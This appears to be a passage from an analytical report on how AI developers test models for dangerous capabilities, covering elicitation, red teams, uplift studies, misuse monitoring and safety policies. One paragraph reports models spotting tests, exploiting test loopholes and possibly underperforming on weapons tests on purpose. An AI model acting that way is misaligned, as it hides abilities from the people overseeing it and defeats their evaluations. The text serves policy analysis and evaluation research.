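The number of attempts also affects the score. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro between 10 and 200 attempts at each puzzle and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts would have an 18% chance of solving a puzzle in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. The right number of attempts depends on the attacker. A 2% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can attack thousands of companies, but it would not be enough for a spy with one target and one chance to avoid detection.

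Retries are one form of elicitation, and testers do not know how much elicitation is enough. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Google researchers improved a model's score on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving it tools and having it reason in steps. They say a developer could put more effort into elicitation than any attacker would, but consider this too cautious to be a good use of time. A developer would also find it hard to do, because it has only weeks or months before release, while outsiders have years afterwards.

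Changes in how models behave have made testing harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves differently in a test could hide a dangerous ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, with a section on whether the model recognised the weapons tests and deliberately did badly.

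### High scores without attacks

Tests can also exaggerate a danger, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in 2025. One of their reasons was that language models could write convincing phishing emails, but reported phishing had not noticeably risen. They also asked three leading models for help with 100 small tasks that come up during a break-in, worded as ordinary technical questions. The models agreed to help at least 90% of the time, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right only 55% of the time, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because this kind of help would let attackers work a little faster but would not let a beginner carry out an attack.

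Lukošiūtė and Swanda's other example is a way of fooling image-recognition programs. In a 2013 paper, researchers reported that they could make a program misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. By early 2025, about 7,700 publications on these altered images had cited the paper, and some researchers had shown attacks that might fool self-driving cars. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used the technique to cause harm. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, but people who want to fool a camera also have easier methods, such as wearing a mask.

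In 2026, criminals began using ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks in large numbers to break into computers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had written earlier that such frameworks often required "immense skill to build" and that more attackers might adopt them if this changed. Free frameworks removed that obstacle, and cheaper models became more capable at about the same time. The early tests of hacking ability had therefore given a largely valid warning, but attackers still lacked some of what they needed to use that ability.

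A capability score does not show whether criminals will take up an ability in two years or never. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest also asking whether the ability would cut attackers' costs, let them attack more targets, require little expertise and help them avoid defences. The image-fooling technique does badly on most of these questions because a mask is cheaper and simpler. ARTEX does well on at least the first three. These questions help compare known uses, but they can't be applied to a use nobody has proposed.

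Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testers should measure as many as possible. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. That is fair when a test takes a lot of researchers' time. But many tests of computer skills run automatically, and running an unnecessary one may take less time than arguing about whether to skip it.

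### Searching for new uses

Red teams, groups that act as attackers, could look for uses that nobody has listed, but companies usually tell them which dangers to investigate. An open-ended red team would instead receive the model and a broad instruction to find ways of causing serious harm. Goldstein and Sastry point out that a company's own staff know the model best but may know little about weapons or crime, and may have an incentive not to look for new dangers in a product their employer wants to sell. Outside testers know more about other fields, but the company will often make them sign confidentiality agreements, which could discourage them from warning the public.

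The choice of people probably matters a lot. Ukrainian soldiers who had raced drones as a hobby saw how to use them as weapons, and gangs that had already infected thousands of computers for bank fraud moved into ransomware. An open-ended team might therefore do better with fraud investigators, former soldiers and engineers than with AI specialists alone. Such people are expensive to hire, and the team would have no obvious stopping point. If it found no dangerous uses, the developer would not know whether any existed.

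AI models could do some of the searching. Goldstein and Sastry note that models can generate test cases with little effort, and that evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one. Harmful plans may be harder to evaluate. In the Stanford experiment on research proposals, even experts were poor at judging which ideas would work until someone had tried them. A model could produce thousands of suggestions in a day, and specialists might then spend months finding the few worth attention.

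Researchers could also run uplift studies in which participants choose the harmful use themselves. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. The paper measures uplift by dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as the most serious kind of warning.

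Vaccaro and colleagues' design would suit an open-ended study well. The group with only AI would show whether a model could devise a plan by itself or needed a person to ask the right questions. A plan that appeared only in the groups with AI would be a warning sign even if those groups' plans were no better on average. But the design needs many participants and months of work, and an open-ended version would add the grading and ethical problems that make fixed tasks attractive.

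Any successful search produces harmful ideas that could spread. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in a 1999 memo that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A company that publishes a new idea might therefore give it to people who had a motive to use it but had not thought of it. If the company keeps the idea secret, other scientists can't check whether the danger is real, and most people who could defend against it will not know about it.

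Computer security has a partial solution. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the program's maker first and publishes the details after the maker has fixed it. This works less well when no single organisation can fix the problem. Young and Yung's 1996 warning about ransomware advised keeping backups, for example, but no single organisation could have protected the world's companies. For a new biological threat, it may be safer to tell a few trusted scientists and officials, and to publish only defences that do not reveal the attack.

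### Retesting, profiles and monitoring

When someone releases a new agentic framework, repeating existing automated tests is cheaper than running a trial like Active Site's. Developers could have run their older models in ARTEX within days of its release, because automated tests need no volunteers or laboratory. A single attempt at a simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $1 to $85, while the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Developers would still have to pay staff to watch for new frameworks and adapt the tests to them.

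Retesting is less useful for open-weight models, which the developer can't withdraw, though it could still warn defenders and help other developers decide what to release. Retesting a model with a new framework may show that it is better at breaking into networks than its developer thought, but it won't reveal kinds of harm that nobody tests for.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest saving time by using a model's benchmark scores to predict how much it would help people cause harm. They would run a full trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction was worrying. This could work well for small updates to a model. It would be less reliable after a new framework appeared, because the published scores would stay the same while the model became more useful to attackers.

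Profiles of likely users would make test results easier to interpret. In Zhang's survey, the coding company Magic described an attacker with three months, $1 million to spend on computing and the skills of a talented computer science student. Others used vague terms such as "well-resourced", and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers. Zhang asks whether a test with five attempts or 100 better reflects how many attempts an attacker could make. A profile like Magic's helps answer this and takes little effort to write.

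A precise profile may make testers overlook people who don't fit it. A profile of a typical computer extortionist in 2010 would probably not have described the bank-fraud gangs that later installed CryptoLocker. Profiles also describe what people are able to do without showing which uses they have thought of, although a tester could use profiles to ask which groups have an expensive problem that AI might solve.

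Monitoring real misuse is the only one of these methods that can find a new use without anyone at the company thinking of it first. Anthropic discovered how GTG-1002 worked by noticing suspicious activity on its service. Developers can then add the new use to their tests, as Google did with the attempts its analysts had recorded. But monitoring finds a use only after someone has tried it, which is too late if the first attempt could kill many people. Monitoring also requires a company to examine its customers' activity, and some customers will reasonably object.

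Goldstein and Sastry warn that the known cases may be unrepresentative because attackers try to hide. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because their developers often can't see how people use them. ARTEX attackers seem to have relied mainly on Chinese models, so an American company that watched only its own customers would have missed much of their activity. Security companies and government agencies that investigate break-ins can fill part of this gap by sharing what they find.

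### Whether anyone has to look for unlisted risks

Company policies require little open-ended searching for new risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its critical levels on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Under it, Google will continue to assess whether there are other areas of serious risk, but the document gives no method or timetable. After a model's first release, Google reassesses later versions mainly when their abilities have changed significantly. It may test more often if AI is progressing quickly, and it tries to learn from monitoring, but a new software framework built by someone else does not automatically trigger a new assessment.

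Under the same policy, Google considers a model's severe risks acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels Google has defined. The tests can't fully support that conclusion. They may show that the model is unlikely to contribute much to the scenarios Google has studied, but they provide less evidence about other scenarios. The inability argument covers only those other scenarios that depend on a skill the model lacks.

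OpenAI's approach to this problem has changed. In the first version of its safety framework, from December 2023, it promised a continuing effort to identify unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Under the April 2025 version, it closely tracks a danger only if several conditions are met, including that OpenAI can measure the danger. Other dangers can go on a list for further research. This is a practical way to set priorities, but a use that nobody has imagined can't be closely tracked, because OpenAI can't measure it.

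The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights, and must consider information from past incidents and similar models. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

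The code requires companies to look for unlisted risks but largely lets them decide how hard to look. A company could do little more than hold a few meetings, write down some familiar dangers and give its testers an afternoon to explore. Regulators could discourage this by asking how many hours the testers spent, what expertise they had and which ideas they rejected. Those records would be sensitive, because an idea that a company rejects as unworkable one year could work with the next year's models.
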